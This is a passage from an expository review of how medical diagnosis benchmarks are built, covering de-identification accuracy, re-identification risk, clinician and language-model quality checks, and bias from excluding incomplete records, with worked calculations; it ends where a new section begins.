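*Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification* (Kuo, Soltan and colleagues, 2025) compared nine tools on 3,650 records from a group of Oxford hospitals. The records were 1,000 general radiology reports, 1,000 reports on tissue samples, and 1,650 requests and reports for scans of the arm and shoulder. Two clinicians marked every identifying word in each record and settled disagreements by discussion. Of the 479,760 words, 17,496 (3.65%) were identifying.

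Recall here is the share of identifying words that a tool removes, and precision is the share of removed words that were identifying. The table compares four of the tools with a single clinician.

| | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| One clinician | 98.6% | 96.7% |
| Microsoft Azure de-identification service | 95.0% | 92.8% |
| GPT-4, shown ten examples | 92.4% | 87.4% |
| AnonCAT, after training on local records | 85.0% | 97.8% |
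| Llama 3 8B, shown five examples | 99.0% | 7.7% |

The small Llama model had the highest recall, but it removed about 12 harmless words for every identifying one. The clinicians, by contrast, disagreed only when one of them had overlooked a word, and they agreed on what it was once somebody pointed it out.

Clinicians can miss many of the identifiers in medical notes. *Towards Automatic Generation of Shareable Synthetic Clinical Notes Using Neural Language Models* (2019) cites a 2008 experiment in which 14 clinicians searched 130 notes for identifiers. Individual clinicians found between 63% and 94% of them.

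Many of the tools' errors come from local conventions in how records are written. AnonCAT initially found only 24% of the telephone numbers because it did not recognise internal extensions and pager numbers. After training on 365 local records, it found 99%, but its recall for names fell from 98% to 79%. GPT-4's F1 was 0.95 on the tissue reports, which follow a template, and 0.67 on free-text reports of arm X-rays.

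The Oxford figures apply only partly to neurology. The dataset has no clinic letters or discharge summaries, where family and social histories appear. Of its 6,901 names, just 31 belonged to patients or relatives, too few to measure how well a tool removes patients' own names. Kuo and colleagues ran the tools in spring 2024, and newer models do better.

Palacios and colleagues tested eight newer language models on 100 notes from a children's cancer department in Texas, with 5,322 marked identifiers. The best overall, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, had 96.0% recall and 88.3% precision. TiDE, Stanford's purpose-built system, had 75.9% recall, though it ran without the list of known patient details it normally uses. TiDE nearly matched the best language model on 49 paediatric neurology notes from the same hospital, where most identifiers were ordinary. It found about 97% of them with or without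 its list, and its F1 was 0.87, against 0.89 for the best language model.

More troubling, the human annotators who produced the answer key had missed some identifiers. The language models removed 414 items that the annotators had not marked, and at first these counted as errors. An expert examined 49 of them, and all 49 were real identifiers, such as codes for operating rooms. The team then re-annotated the ten notes with the most disagreement, and Sonnet 4.6's recall on them fell from 97% to 85%. These notes were the worst cases, so the drop across all 100 would be smaller. Still, the accuracy of any published recall depends on how thoroughly the annotators marked the identifiers, and Oxford's clinicians may have overlooked some too.

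When Palacios and colleagues told the model to look for staff names, pager numbers, hospital abbreviations and building names, it found 48 of the 61 local identifiers it had previously missed. They wrote these instructions after studying errors on the same notes, so the gain will probably be smaller at a new hospital, which will also need its own list.

Hospitals may also be unwilling to send unprotected notes to an outside company. Palacios and colleagues used a cloud service under a contract that barred the provider from keeping the text. In *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors*, Burkin (2026) combined a language model run on local hardware with fixed rules and an older kind of detector. On nursing notes, this combination found 98.9% of identifiers, but its precision was about 54%, so nearly half of what it removed was not identifying information. A version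 that was more cautious about removing text found 96.5% of identifiers at 83% precision.

Even a recall of 99% leaves many records exposed. If a record has 20 identifiers and the tool misses each one independently with a probability of 1%, then

share of records with at least one identifier left = 1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18

If each record in a 1,000-record benchmark had 20 identifiers, a tool with 99% recall would leave at least one identifier in about 182 records. With 95% recall, the figure for the Microsoft service, about 642 records would still contain one. The risk is higher for longer notes. The Texas cancer notes had 53 identifiers on average, so even 99% recall would leave at least one in 41% of them.

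Misses are not independent, since a tool that fails to recognise a hospital's abbreviation will miss it everywhere. At 99% recall, the tool misses about 200 identifiers in the 1,000 records, but these could be spread across 200 records or confined to ten that it failed to process. A missed identifier is also not always dangerous. A doctor's surname narrows the search for a patient, whereas the patient's own surname may be enough to identify them.

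### What a neurology record loses

Timing is often the best clue in neurology. A stroke begins within seconds, Guillain-Barré syndrome (an immune attack on the nerves) develops over days to weeks, and Parkinson's disease over years. If a tool redacts the dates of both the first symptom and the admission, the model can't distinguish these courses unless the note also describes them in words. Clock times without dates can also mislead. A man "last seen well at 21:30 on [DATE]" and "found at 06:10 on [DATE]" may have been ill for under 9 hours or for more than 32. Consistent date shifting preserves these intervals, so it is the better choice for a neurology benchmark.

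Capping ages does little harm to diagnosis, because few diagnoses depend on whether a patient is 91 or 97. Deleting ages does more harm, because a model then has to judge memory loss without knowing whether the patient is 45 or 95.

Travel and occupation can point to a cause. Seizures in someone who grew up where pork tapeworm is common may come from larvae in the brain, and a welder with stiffness and slow movements may have breathed in too much manganese. Safe Harbor allows countries and US states to stay in the text, so a tool that strips out every place name removes more than the law requires. Occupation is not on Safe Harbor's list of identifiers, but an unusual occupation can fall under the catch-all item.

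Family history raises a similar conflict. Removing the name from "Her mother, Ellen, developed Huntington's disease at 41" loses no medical information. The relationship, the disease and the age are medical evidence, because a child of an affected parent has a one-in-two chance of inheriting the disease. But in a large family with several affected members, these facts may be enough for an acquaintance to recognise the family.

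Many neurological diseases and signs are named after people, and software can mistake these terms for patients' names. *De-identification of primary care electronic medical records free-text data in Ontario, Canada* reports that the software protected only about 25 such terms and that the researchers added 600 more. They also had to stop it from treating "C6C7T1", a stretch of the spine, as a Canadian postal code. If "Babinski" disappears from "Babinski positive on the left", the model loses a sign of damage to the brain or spinal cord. If "Parkinson's" disappears from the past history, the model may lose the diagnosis it should give. This can accidentally reduce answer leakage, but only for diseases named after people, so it makes Parkinson's disease harder to diagnose than multiple sclerosis for reasons unrelated to medicine.

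Aghakasiri, Zambare and colleagues (2025), in *Not What the Doctor Ordered*, measured how often de-identification tools change a record's medical content by removing text they should have kept. They ran the tools on 204 Canadian referral letters to rheumatologists and on 2,000 MIMIC discharge summaries whose gaps they had filled with invented details. For three tools on each set, a computer scientist and a physician examined 500 wrong removals. The share that changed the medical content ranged from 3% to 89%, and physicians rated most of these changes as serious.

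These percentages can mislead because the tools made very different numbers of errors. On the referral letters, Llama 3.3, a larger and newer model than the one in Oxford, wrongly removed about 12 words per letter, and 18% of its wrong removals changed the medical content. A combination of two older tools wrongly removed about 145 words per letter, but only 3% of those removals changed the medical content. If the samples are typical, Llama damaged about two medically relevant words per letter and the combination about four.

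The F1 scores of three tools fell by 5% to 25% as the notes grew longer, which suggests the tools would do poorly on hospital records as long as those in XMEMRs.

### Scores on the same notes before and after

The most direct way to measure de-identification's effect on a benchmark is to give a model both the original and de-identified versions of the same notes. Ralevski, Taiyab and colleagues (2024) did this in *Using Large Language Models to Abstract Complex Social Determinants of Health*, with GPT-4 and 539 notes on pregnant women at an American health system. GPT-4 had to find the 223 notes about patients who currently had no stable housing. The team prepared one version with all identifiers replaced and dates shifted, and another with the dates unchanged.

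| Version of the notes | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.906 | 0.831 | 0.867 |
| Identifiers replaced, dates kept | 0.834 | 0.849 | 0.841 |
| Identifiers replaced, dates shifted | 0.812 | 0.862 | 0.836 |

In whole notes, GPT-4 found about 202 of the 223 in the original text, 186 after identifiers were replaced, and 181 after dates were also shifted. Most of the loss therefore came from replacing names and places. The software had replaced towns where patients lived with the names of medical facilities and, in one case, a jail, and GPT-4 then sometimes misjudged the patient's housing. Shifted dates made some past housing problems look current.

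The last five notes are weak evidence against date shifting, because GPT-4's answers vary slightly from run to run. Ralevski and colleagues attribute the small rise in precision to the same variation.

Housing status depends on places far more than most diagnoses do, so the loss for a typical neurology benchmark is probably smaller. Tests outside medicine support this. *End-to-end pseudonymization of fine-tuned clinical BERT models* describes work by Lothritz and colleagues on eight language tasks, in which de-identification lowered scores only a little and surrogates did less harm than the other methods. But the average could hide large losses on the few records where a date, a journey or an eponym decides the diagnosis.

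A drop of three points in F1 would still be larger than RE-MCDF's lead over the next method on XMEMRs. The drop would not necessarily change the ranking, since every method uses the same altered text, but a score on de-identified records can understate how well the model would do on the hospital's own files. A hospital that builds a benchmark has both versions and could report the difference without releasing any original notes.

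### Is a de-identified record safe to publish?

Besides missed identifiers, other details left in a note can reveal who the patient is. *DIRI* (2024) examines whether a language model could still identify patients if a tool had removed every identifier. Its system learned to combine harmless-looking details and match redacted notes to people in a hospital database.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Paradox of De-identification*, tested a re-identification attack. They took 222,949 notes on 170,283 patients at a New York hospital and removed the identifiers with Philter, a widely used tool. They then trained a small language model to predict six facts from the remaining text: the patient's sex, borough, type of insurance and neighbourhood income, and the year and month of the note. They searched the full patient list for people who matched these predictions and picked one of them at random.

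The model guessed the patient's sex correctly more than 99.7% of the time. Jiang and colleagues scored its guesses of the patient's borough on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. It scored 83 with the original notes, 78 with the de-identified notes and 59 with only the diagnosis. Removing the identifiers therefore removed little of the information about where patients lived.

Naming the patient was much harder. At best, the attack identified the right person for 0.34% of notes, about 37 times the rate of an attacker who always guesses the most common answer. In a benchmark of 1,000 records, that would be three or four patients, and the attacker would not know which of the 1,000 guesses were correct.

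The attack assumed that the attacker had a complete list of the hospital's patients and could train on notes from the same hospital with the answers attached. An outsider would usually have neither, although 1,000 training notes were enough to beat chance. But Jiang and colleagues used a small language model from 2018 and did not use social media or news reports to narrow the choice. The rate for a typical benchmark could therefore be higher or lower than 0.34%.

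News reports can make a re-identification attack far more successful. Palacios and colleagues cite a study of Washington State hospital discharge data, which included the hospital, diagnosis and attending physician but no names or addresses. Newspaper stories about 81 named patients were enough to match 35 of them (43%) to a single record. These patients' hospital stays had made the news, so the figure does not apply to the average patient, but it does show that the risk varies widely between patients.

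The risk of re-identification is higher still for patients with rare diseases. In a hypothetical city of 500,000 people, a disease that affects 1 in 100,000 has about five patients. Safe Harbor lets a record keep the patient's sex and, for anyone under 90, exact age, which together will usually narrow the five to one. Readers can easily identify the city if the developers name their hospital in the paper. The same city might have 1,000 strokes a year, so age and sex would still leave a dozen or more candidates for many of those records.

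Developers may train models on published notes, and those models can create a further privacy risk. *De-identification is not enough* describes a classifier trained on de-identified notes. Someone who already had a patient's note could tell with fair success whether the classifier had been trained on it. This can harm the patient by revealing a diagnosis if, for example, everyone in the dataset has Huntington's disease.

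A de-identified record is usually safe to publish if it describes a routine stroke or migraine, but may not be if it involves a rare disease, an unusual life story or a case that reached the newspapers. Safe Harbor removes the same list of identifiers from every record. Expert Determination can treat records differently, for instance by replacing an exact age with a ten-year band or keeping the riskiest records out of the public set. Controlled access, which releases data only to approved users who accept conditions of use, gives some protection against identifying details that the tools and experts have missed.

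## Quality control by clinicians

The phrase "checked by senior clinicians" means little unless the developers state what the clinicians checked, how many records they reviewed, whether they worked independently and what happened when one of them objected.

### What there is to check

The source record is the hospital's own file, and its mistakes were made during the patient's stay. For example, a doctor may have copied a medication list from an earlier admission without updating it.

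The edited test item is the text that the model reads, after the developers have removed identifying details and trimmed or reformatted the record. These edits can introduce errors. For example, a faulty date shift could make a stroke that began the night before admission appear to have begun a week earlier.

The evidence may not support the reference diagnosis, or the list of diagnoses may be incomplete. For example, the list may omit atrial fibrillation even though the ECG shows it.

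A clinician who reads only the test item can judge whether the diagnosis fits the text, but can't tell whether the text still matches the chart. A clinician who checks the item against the chart line by line may not question whether the ward's diagnosis was right.

Reviewers can either approve a proposed answer or work out their own without seeing it. The second way takes longer, but it prevents anchoring, the tendency to accept an answer one has already seen.

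### Three review procedures

Three benchmarks from 2026 show how widely quality control procedures differ. In *CLINICALMC*, Hou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) followed patients from admission to discharge. Their group overlaps with the one that built MSDiagnosis. In *PhysicianBench*, Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues (2026) turned specialists' consultations into tasks that a model carries out in a simulated record system. In *EHRBench*, Xie, Han and colleagues (2026) generated nearly a million questions from coded hospital data.

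| | ClinicalMC | PhysicianBench | EHRBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 7,079 cases | 100 tasks | 960,067 questions |
| Main checkers | Three medical students, two clinicians, then three other senior clinicians | 11 physicians | Software with a medical knowledge base |
| Amount checked | Students: all cases. Two clinicians: 30%. Senior panel: 4,000 cases | Every task | Every proposed link between two medical events |
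| After an objection | Students revise the case | A language model redrafts, and physicians approve or reject each edit | Software discards the link |

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote much of ClinicalMC by rewriting English case reports as hospital records, splitting each stay into progress notes and drafting the initial treatment plans. The three students checked whether GPT-4o had invented or dropped notes and whether the test results were intact. They discarded a case if all three rejected it. If only one or two objected, they reworked it until all three agreed. The two clinicians then checked random samples and sent faulty cases back until at least 95% of a sample passed. One reason to have students check first is that they earned $5–20 an hour, while the clinicians earned $50–100.

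Three senior clinicians who had not taken part in this review then judged 4,000 cases on six yes-or-no criteria, including the diagnosis and the treatment plan. They failed 6.7% of the cases, so about one in 15 was still faulty after two rounds of review. The true failure rate may be higher. A case has to pass all six criteria, and the lowest pass rate on any one of them was 91.9%, so the overall pass rate can't be 93.3% unless the 91.9% covers only part of the sample, such as one of the two languages.

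The team corrected the faulty cases that the panel found, but the panel never saw the other 3,079 cases. At the same error rate, about 206 of those would be faulty. The panel also judged only whether GPT-4o's treatment plans were appropriate. A plan can be appropriate without being the one the patient's doctors chose, and a model that suggests an equally good alternative may lose points.

Physicians review each PhysicianBench task far more closely, spending about 20 minutes per round on a checklist that covers clear instructions, sound reasoning, omissions, patient safety and agreement with the record. Tasks needed at least two rounds on average, so reviewing all 100 took at least about 67 hours of physicians' time.

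The reviewers' job was to confirm that each task reflected the specialist's original answer, so a subtle mistake by the specialist would probably go uncorrected. Eight of the 11 reviewers work in internal medicine and none is a neurologist, although three tasks are neurological. An internist would notice a dangerous dose but might miss that a drug is a poor choice for one type of seizure.

Liu and colleagues also altered the records to protect patients. They shifted laboratory values, dropped some diagnoses, inserted others and had a language model rewrite the notes. The reviewers worked from the altered records, so they could find contradictions within a record but not differences from the patient's real chart.

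Physicians could not review EHRBench's 62,786 question templates in this way, because at 40 minutes each the work would take one person about 20 working years. Instead, a language model processed the diagnoses, prescriptions and procedures coded for each hospital stay and proposed links between them, such as "insulin treats high blood sugar". Software looked up each link in SemMedDB, a database of statements extracted automatically from the abstracts of medical papers, and kept only links that the database supported and did not contradict. A similar lookup removed answer options that were meant to be wrong but might have been right.

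Of 465,748 proposed links, 62,786 were kept and became templates. Each template produces up to 16 questions through rewording and changes to the answer options, so one bad link can spoil all of them.

This method tests whether a link is true in general but not whether it applies to the patient. Valproate, for example, treats epilepsy and also prevents migraine. If a patient with both diseases takes it for migraine, the database will still support a question that links it to the epilepsy. The procedure also takes diagnoses from billing codes without comparing them with the clinicians' notes.

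Xie and colleagues checked 225 rejected links by hand and judged about 24% of them clinically plausible. If that share holds for all the rejected links, the software discarded roughly 97,000 plausible links, more than it kept. They justify this loss as necessary to keep only well-supported links. However, they report no similar check of the links they kept, which would have shown users how many questions are wrong.

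The topic list puts 4,047 questions under infections of newborns, although the records seem to come mainly from adults. The software may have filed ordinary urinary tract infections under the code for newborns. This may affect only the topic labels, but a clinician checking the data would probably have questioned it immediately.

Xie and colleagues also argue that the benchmark must be reliable because newer and larger models score higher on it. This is evidence that most of the answers are meaningful, but a benchmark with 10% wrong answers could rank the models in the same order. When the team used two other language models to regenerate questions for 400 patients, the ranking barely changed, but scores were 5 to 11 points lower than on the original model's questions.

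### What a sample check proves

Suppose clinicians check 100 randomly chosen records and find no errors. If a share p of all records is faulty, the chance of this result is

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰

With an error rate of 3%, the chance of finding no errors in 100 records is 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. An error-free sample of 100 therefore rules out error rates above 3% at 95% confidence, but not a rate of 2%. For error-free samples of other sizes, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of records checked.

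| Records checked, no errors found | Highest plausible error rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

If clinicians check a sample of 100 records from a benchmark of 1,000 and find no errors, up to about 30 records in the benchmark could still be faulty. If they find five faulty records, the true error rate is probably between 2% and 11%. The random check of CMEMR was reported without numbers, so readers cannot use it to put an upper limit on the error rate.

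The calculation assumes the clinicians notice every error. If they notice only two out of three, a clean sample of 100 is compatible with an error rate of about 4.5%. A larger sample doesn't remove this problem. ClinicalMC's panel reviewed enough cases to measure the rate of visible errors to within about 0.8 percentage points, but its figure excludes any error the panel overlooked.

Sampling until a batch passes can also mislead. Suppose 10% of a large batch is faulty, and clinicians draw 30 records with a pass mark of 95%, which allows one error. The batch has an 18% chance of passing. If it fails and the team corrects only the errors in the sample, the rest of the batch stays about as faulty, and the chance of passing at least once in three draws is about 46%. Hou and colleagues do not give their batch sizes. This risk would be small with samples of many hundreds.

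### Errors in published benchmarks

Audits of published medical benchmarks have found many wrong answers. MedCalc-Bench had the highest error rate. It tests whether models can use a description of a patient to calculate medical scores such as the Glasgow Coma Scale, which grades how conscious a patient is. The benchmark's developers used GPT-4 to extract the values from each description and a script to compute the answer.

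In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to recalculate the 1,047 test answers without access to the originals. They ran it five times on each question and generally accepted an answer if at least four runs agreed. By this method, at least 27% of the original answers were probably wrong or impossible to compute. An earlier review by clinicians had recommended removing only 10.3% of the questions.

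Some errors were obvious. GPT-4 had apparently mistaken a haemoglobin value for albumin, which gave a physiologically impossible result. The script for the Glasgow Coma Scale counted one component twice. Another question required a correction meant for high blood sugar, but the patient's was low.

Three physicians then worked out the answers to 50 of the most disputed questions, in most cases without seeing either version. The original answer agreed with theirs in 10 cases and the recalculated one in 37. Ye and colleagues chose these 50 because the two versions differed so much, so the original answers to the other questions are correct much more than 20% of the time.

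Four leading models scored between 62.5% and 69.4% when graded against the original answers, and 16 to 23 points higher against the corrected ones. The true gain may be smaller, because most corrections came from Gemini and other models may share its mistakes. Wrong answers also harm training. A small model that Ye and colleagues trained on the original answers scored 13.5 points lower on the physicians' 50 questions than an identical model trained on the recalculated answers.

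A more recent audit found a smaller effect. For *From Small to Large* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 examined the published answers to 612 medical multiple-choice questions. Most were questions that leading models disagreed on or that all twelve tested models had missed. Claude flagged 136 answers as wrong, ambiguous, outdated or no better than an alternative. A second reviewer, told to defend the published answers, accepted 125 of the flags. The audit targeted suspicious questions, so the share of flagged answers in the whole benchmark is probably well below 125 out of 612.

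Removing the 125 questions raised every model's score by two to three points and changed the ranking only between two DeepSeek models that had been tied. The audit also suggests looking for errors in questions where most models choose the same "wrong" option. On 94 of the questions that every model missed, at least eight of the twelve models chose the same option, and the published answer was doubtful in 59 of those 94.

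Wrong reference answers usually lower the scores of good models more than those of weak ones. Suppose one model is right on 90% of questions and another on 60%, and 20% of the reference answers are wrong. If a model gets credit only when both its answer and the reference answer are right, and the two kinds of error are unrelated, the models score 72% and 48%. The gap shrinks from 30 points to 24. Errors in the reference answers can therefore make scores badly misleading without changing how the models rank.

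### Do senior clinicians guarantee quality?

Experience surely helps clinicians judge records, but their approval doesn't prove that the records are sound. Developers often offer the seniority of their reviewers as proof of quality, reasoning that diagnosis takes judgement and that experienced specialists have the best judgement. Shen and colleagues do this with the three neurologists who checked XMEMRs. Yet clinicians had already reviewed ClinicalMC when the senior panel found faults in one case out of 15, and clinicians who search notes for identifiers also overlook some.

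The reasoning also depends on several specialists correcting one another's mistakes, but specialists from the same department may share the same habits. If a department attributes most dizziness in older patients to poor blood flow at the back of the brain, three of its neurologists might all approve that diagnosis for a patient whose problem is in the inner ear. The reviewers of ClinicalMC agreed well, with a score of 0.85 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but a high score could come from either sound judgement or shared habits.

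Reviewers who treated the patients may find a record convincing because they remember facts it omits. They may also be reluctant to mark their own diagnosis as wrong. Shen and colleagues do not say whether the three neurologists had treated any of the patients in XMEMRs. Liu and colleagues reduced this risk by giving each specialist's answer to a separate panel.

Finally, the reviewers may belong to the team whose work depends on the result. The three physicians who settled the disputed MedCalc-Bench answers had co-written the paper that criticised the benchmark. In most cases the team hid both versions from them, which limited the room for bias. The risk is greater when a team builds a benchmark to test its own system, because reviewers who know the system's strengths may favour records that suit it. The team can reduce this risk with little effort by finishing the review before it runs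 any model on the records.

Defenders of expert review can accept all of this but argue that no cheaper check catches clinical implausibility. EHRBench partly supports them. Simple software can find an empty field or a duplicate record, but it will not flag a patient with a "first seizure" who already takes two epilepsy drugs. Until recently only a clinician would have noticed this, but language models can now catch some such problems.

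### Language models as first-pass checkers

Language models are often right when they flag an error. A physician reviewed seven of the MedCalc-Bench answers that Gemini had flagged and agreed with all seven flags. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because he chose the cases himself. Even if he had chosen them at random, seven out of seven would be compatible with a model whose flags are right only 65% of the time. In the audit for *From Small to Large*, the second review upheld 92% of the flags, but a language model did that review too, and clinicians have not yet checked the results.

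Language models are less reliable at supplying the correct answer. Gemini's recalculated answers differed from the physicians' in 13 of the 50 disputed cases. A mismatch between a model's answer and the reference diagnosis is therefore a good reason to recheck the record, but not to replace the diagnosis without asking a clinician.

The number of errors that models miss is harder to measure, because developers rarely have people check the records that a model has passed. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) did this for image benchmarks by having one person label pictures without seeing the existing labels. The automated judges had found about two thirds of the wrong labels in one collection and almost none in another. Results may differ for medical records, but a checker that works on one benchmark can fail on another. Running the same model several times helps only with random errors. Ye and colleagues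 point out that their five runs could all misread a scoring rule in the same way.

The most efficient arrangement is to have a model read every record and clinicians decide on the ones it flags, preferably without seeing its answer. Clinicians should also check a random sample of the records it did not flag. Suppose a model flags 150 of 1,000 neurology records. The clinicians review those 150 and a random 100 of the other 850. If two of the 100 are faulty, about 17 of the 850 probably are, and the number could plausibly be as high as 52. At 20 minutes a record, the 250 reviews would take about 83 hours, compared with 333 hours for all 1,000.

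## Leaving out incomplete or inconsistent records

When reviewers find a gap or a contradiction in a record, many developers leave the record out instead of repairing it or keeping it as it is. The remaining records are easier to read and score, but they may also be easier to diagnose than the ones a model would be given in a hospital.

### Five faults under one label

Exclusion criteria tend to be short. Shen and colleagues, for example, dropped records from XMEMRs for missing information, inconsistent documentation or insufficient diagnostic evidence. These criteria cover faults with very different causes. *Digital Health Data Quality Issues*, a systematic review, found that 114 of 227 papers discussed completeness but tended to treat it as a single property. A neurology record can be deficient in at least five ways.

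| Fault | Neurological example | Would a deployed model meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Test never done | A man with sudden double vision has a pacemaker that rules out an MRI, so he gets only a CT scan | Yes |
| Result not recorded | A neurologist finds that a patient's reflexes are absent but writes only "examined" | Yes, unless someone tells it the result |
| Result lost in extraction | A patient's spinal fluid results are in the laboratory system, but the export covers only blood tests | No, if it can read the whole file |
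| Contradictory entries | A note describes a weak left arm, but the scan report describes a fresh stroke on the left side of the brain, which would weaken the right arm | Yes, unless the developers' own editing caused it |
| Evidence too weak for a firm diagnosis | A woman's hand tingled for 20 minutes and her scan is normal, which could fit a brief loss of blood flow, a migraine or a seizure | Yes |

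A missing spinal fluid result looks the same in the text whether nobody took the sample, nobody wrote down the result or the export dropped it. A developer inside the hospital can find out which happened by checking the test orders and the laboratory system, but people using records collected from a website, such as CMEMR, can't check either.

When extraction loses information, the cause is entirely how the developers built the benchmark, so a model's failure on such a record reveals little about the model. The other faults are part of ordinary care, but if the neurologist didn't write down the absent reflexes, comparing the model with the neurologist is unfair, because the neurologist knew about them and the model has only the file.

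In the case of the tingling hand, the record is complete and sound. The doctors did every sensible test and still don't know the cause. Dropping this record removes a difficult patient from the benchmark.

### What four teams left out

Hou and colleagues dropped 9,675 of their 11,900 website records while building MSDiagnosis. They removed 6,804 of these (70%) for missing or repeated fields, 917 as duplicates within a department, 678 because patients had identical profiles, and 1,276 because reviewers objected to them.

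Hou and colleagues name four required fields: the primary, differential and final diagnoses, and the hospital course. Most of these contain answers rather than evidence. The filter could therefore reject a detailed record because the doctor hadn't listed the alternative diagnoses, yet accept a record with few examination details. It should also have removed the 1,989 cases without a diagnostic result, but the team still found them during annotation.

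Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues (2026) used a much more selective procedure in *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, which tested MIRA, an AI agent that works in a simulated hospital record system. Two physicians independently reviewed 600 MIMIC-IV cases of eight diseases, such as appendicitis and pneumonia, against minimum requirements from medical guidelines. The team dropped a case only if both physicians agreed that the data did not allow a diagnosis. This removed 26 cases (4%), including 15 of gallbladder inflammation.

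The physicians judged that the data for those 26 cases lacked something the treating doctors had known, such as a chest X-ray report that a transferred patient had brought on paper. The physicians did not dispute the diagnoses. Ferber and colleagues state that they did not remove cases for being ambiguous or difficult.

Their earlier, automatic filters required the emergency department's diagnosis to correspond to the final one, which removed patients whom the emergency doctors had first admitted for something different. In neurology, the same filter would drop a stroke patient whom the emergency doctors had admitted with an inner ear problem. Such patients are among the most useful for testing a diagnostic system, because doctors misdiagnose them too.

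Some records are left out only because of sampling. Yang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards*, collected 200 records from ten Chinese hospitals and kept 188 after checking them against eligibility criteria. They then drew 50 of the 188 at random within each specialty. Random sampling makes a score less precise but doesn't bias it, although the rule of at least two records per specialty gave small specialties extra weight.

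For the diagnostic test, Yang and colleagues dropped three more records because physicians found the admission notes flawed or ambiguous, which left 47. Their eligibility criteria also excluded diagnoses that depended on laboratory values unavailable at admission. This would often rule out autoimmune encephalitis, an immune attack on the brain, because antibody results can take days to arrive.

The simplest filter is length, which software can check in seconds. Kim, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Open-Source Large Language Models in Psychiatry*, used interview notes from a Korean emergency department and excluded those with fewer than 300 or more than 2,000 tokens "for quality control". But length is a poor measure of quality. A short note may describe a patient who refused to speak, which is itself a psychiatric finding, and a long one may describe a complicated illness.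 Kim and colleagues then drew 50 notes for each of four diagnoses, so their test includes only patients who fit one of the four.

### How much exclusion can change a score

Suppose that developers exclude a share q of all records. A model's accuracy on the full set is the weighted average of its accuracy on the kept and the excluded records:

accuracy on all = (1 − q) × accuracy on kept + q × accuracy on excluded

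Subtracting this from the accuracy on the kept records gives the bias:

accuracy on kept − accuracy on all = q × (accuracy on kept − accuracy on excluded)

If developers exclude 30% of records, and a model is right on 80% of the kept records and 50% of the excluded ones, its accuracy on all records is 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 50% = 71%. The benchmark score is 80%, which is 9 points too high.

The formula also works for an F1 score pooled over all records, as long as q is the excluded records' share of diagnoses (the model's and the reference diagnoses together) instead of their share of records. Excluding a few patients with very long diagnosis lists can therefore change F1 more than you would expect from the number of patients.

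Developers rarely run a model on the records they excluded, so its accuracy on those records is usually unknown. They can still calculate the lowest and highest possible accuracy for all records by assuming the model would get every excluded record wrong, or every one right.

| Example | Share excluded | Accuracy on kept records | Possible accuracy on all records |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRA, final review by physicians | 26 of 600 (4%) | 88.9% | 85.0% to 89.3% |
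| Best models in the DeepSeek study, flawed notes | 3 of 50 (6%) | 63.8% | 60% to 66% |
| Invented benchmark | 30% | 80% | 56% to 86% |
| Invented benchmark that loses as many records as MSDiagnosis did to missing or repeated fields | 57% | 80% | 34% to 91% |

The physicians' review therefore can't have raised MIRA's score by more than four points. The calculation leaves out the earlier automatic filters, whose effect could be larger. When more than half of the records have been removed, the limits are so wide that the benchmark provides almost no information about the full set.

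Excluding records can also change which model ranks first. Suppose 30% of records are excluded, and model A is right on 80% of the kept records and 50% of the excluded ones, while model B is right on 78% and 60%. A leads by two points on the benchmark, but B would lead on the full set of records, 72.6% to 71.0%.

Exclusions can remove easy records as well as hard ones. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) left out suspected strokes without brain imaging, which probably raised the scores, but it also left out cases that were too simple, which probably lowered them.

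### Complete records often come from sicker patients

Doctors order more tests for people who are more seriously ill, so requiring complete records also favours sicker patients. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, measured this in 10,000 patients who had an anaesthetic at one of three New York hospitals. They used the anaesthetist's rating of each patient's health because it did not depend on how complete the record was. The rating runs from healthy to severely ill with a constant threat to life.

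Rusanov and colleagues found that, in the year before an anaesthetic, patients in the sickest of four groups had 5.05 times as many days with laboratory results as healthy patients and 6.85 times as many days with medication orders, after adjusting for age, diagnosis and type of procedure. A quarter of all the patients had no laboratory results. Requiring complete data can therefore exclude a large share of patients. In another study they cite, only 59.7% of 122,270 otherwise eligible patients had sufficient data.

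Excluding incomplete records can also skew a benchmark built from single neurology admissions, although these differ from a year of files on surgical patients. In a hypothetical group of 100 people with headache, 90 have migraine and 10 have a tumour or a bleed. Doctors scan all 10 of the dangerous cases and 20 of the migraine cases. If the benchmark includes only patients with a brain scan, 30 remain, and the share with a dangerous disease rises from a tenth to a third. Doctors probably didn't scan the other 70 because their migraines were easy to diagnose, so excluding them would make the benchmark harder than clinical practice.

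Researchers who evaluate diagnostic tests call this problem spectrum bias. *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases* traces it to Ransohoff and Feinstein, who reported in 1978 that a test's sensitivity (the share of people with the disease who test positive) and specificity (the share of people without the disease who test negative) can differ between groups of patients. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) write in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* that a test developed where a disease is common typically has lower sensitivity and higher specificity where the disease is rarer.

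The effect can be large. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a meta-analysis of MRI scans for ruptured breast implants in which accuracy (presumably measured as an odds ratio) was 14 times higher in studies of women with symptoms.

A study of coronavirus antibody tests, *Spectrum Bias and Individual Strengths of SARS-CoV-2 Serological Tests*, created the bias on purpose. The researchers removed the 241 blood samples with intermediate antibody levels and kept the 615 that were clearly positive or clearly negative. A neurology team that drops every record with "insufficient diagnostic evidence" removes unclear cases in much the same way.

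Some methodologists prefer the term "spectrum effect", because a result from a narrow group of patients is valid for that group. By this reasoning, a benchmark of complete records can give a correct score for complete records. The bias arises when someone quotes that score as if it applied to every patient on the ward.

### What happens when researchers delete information

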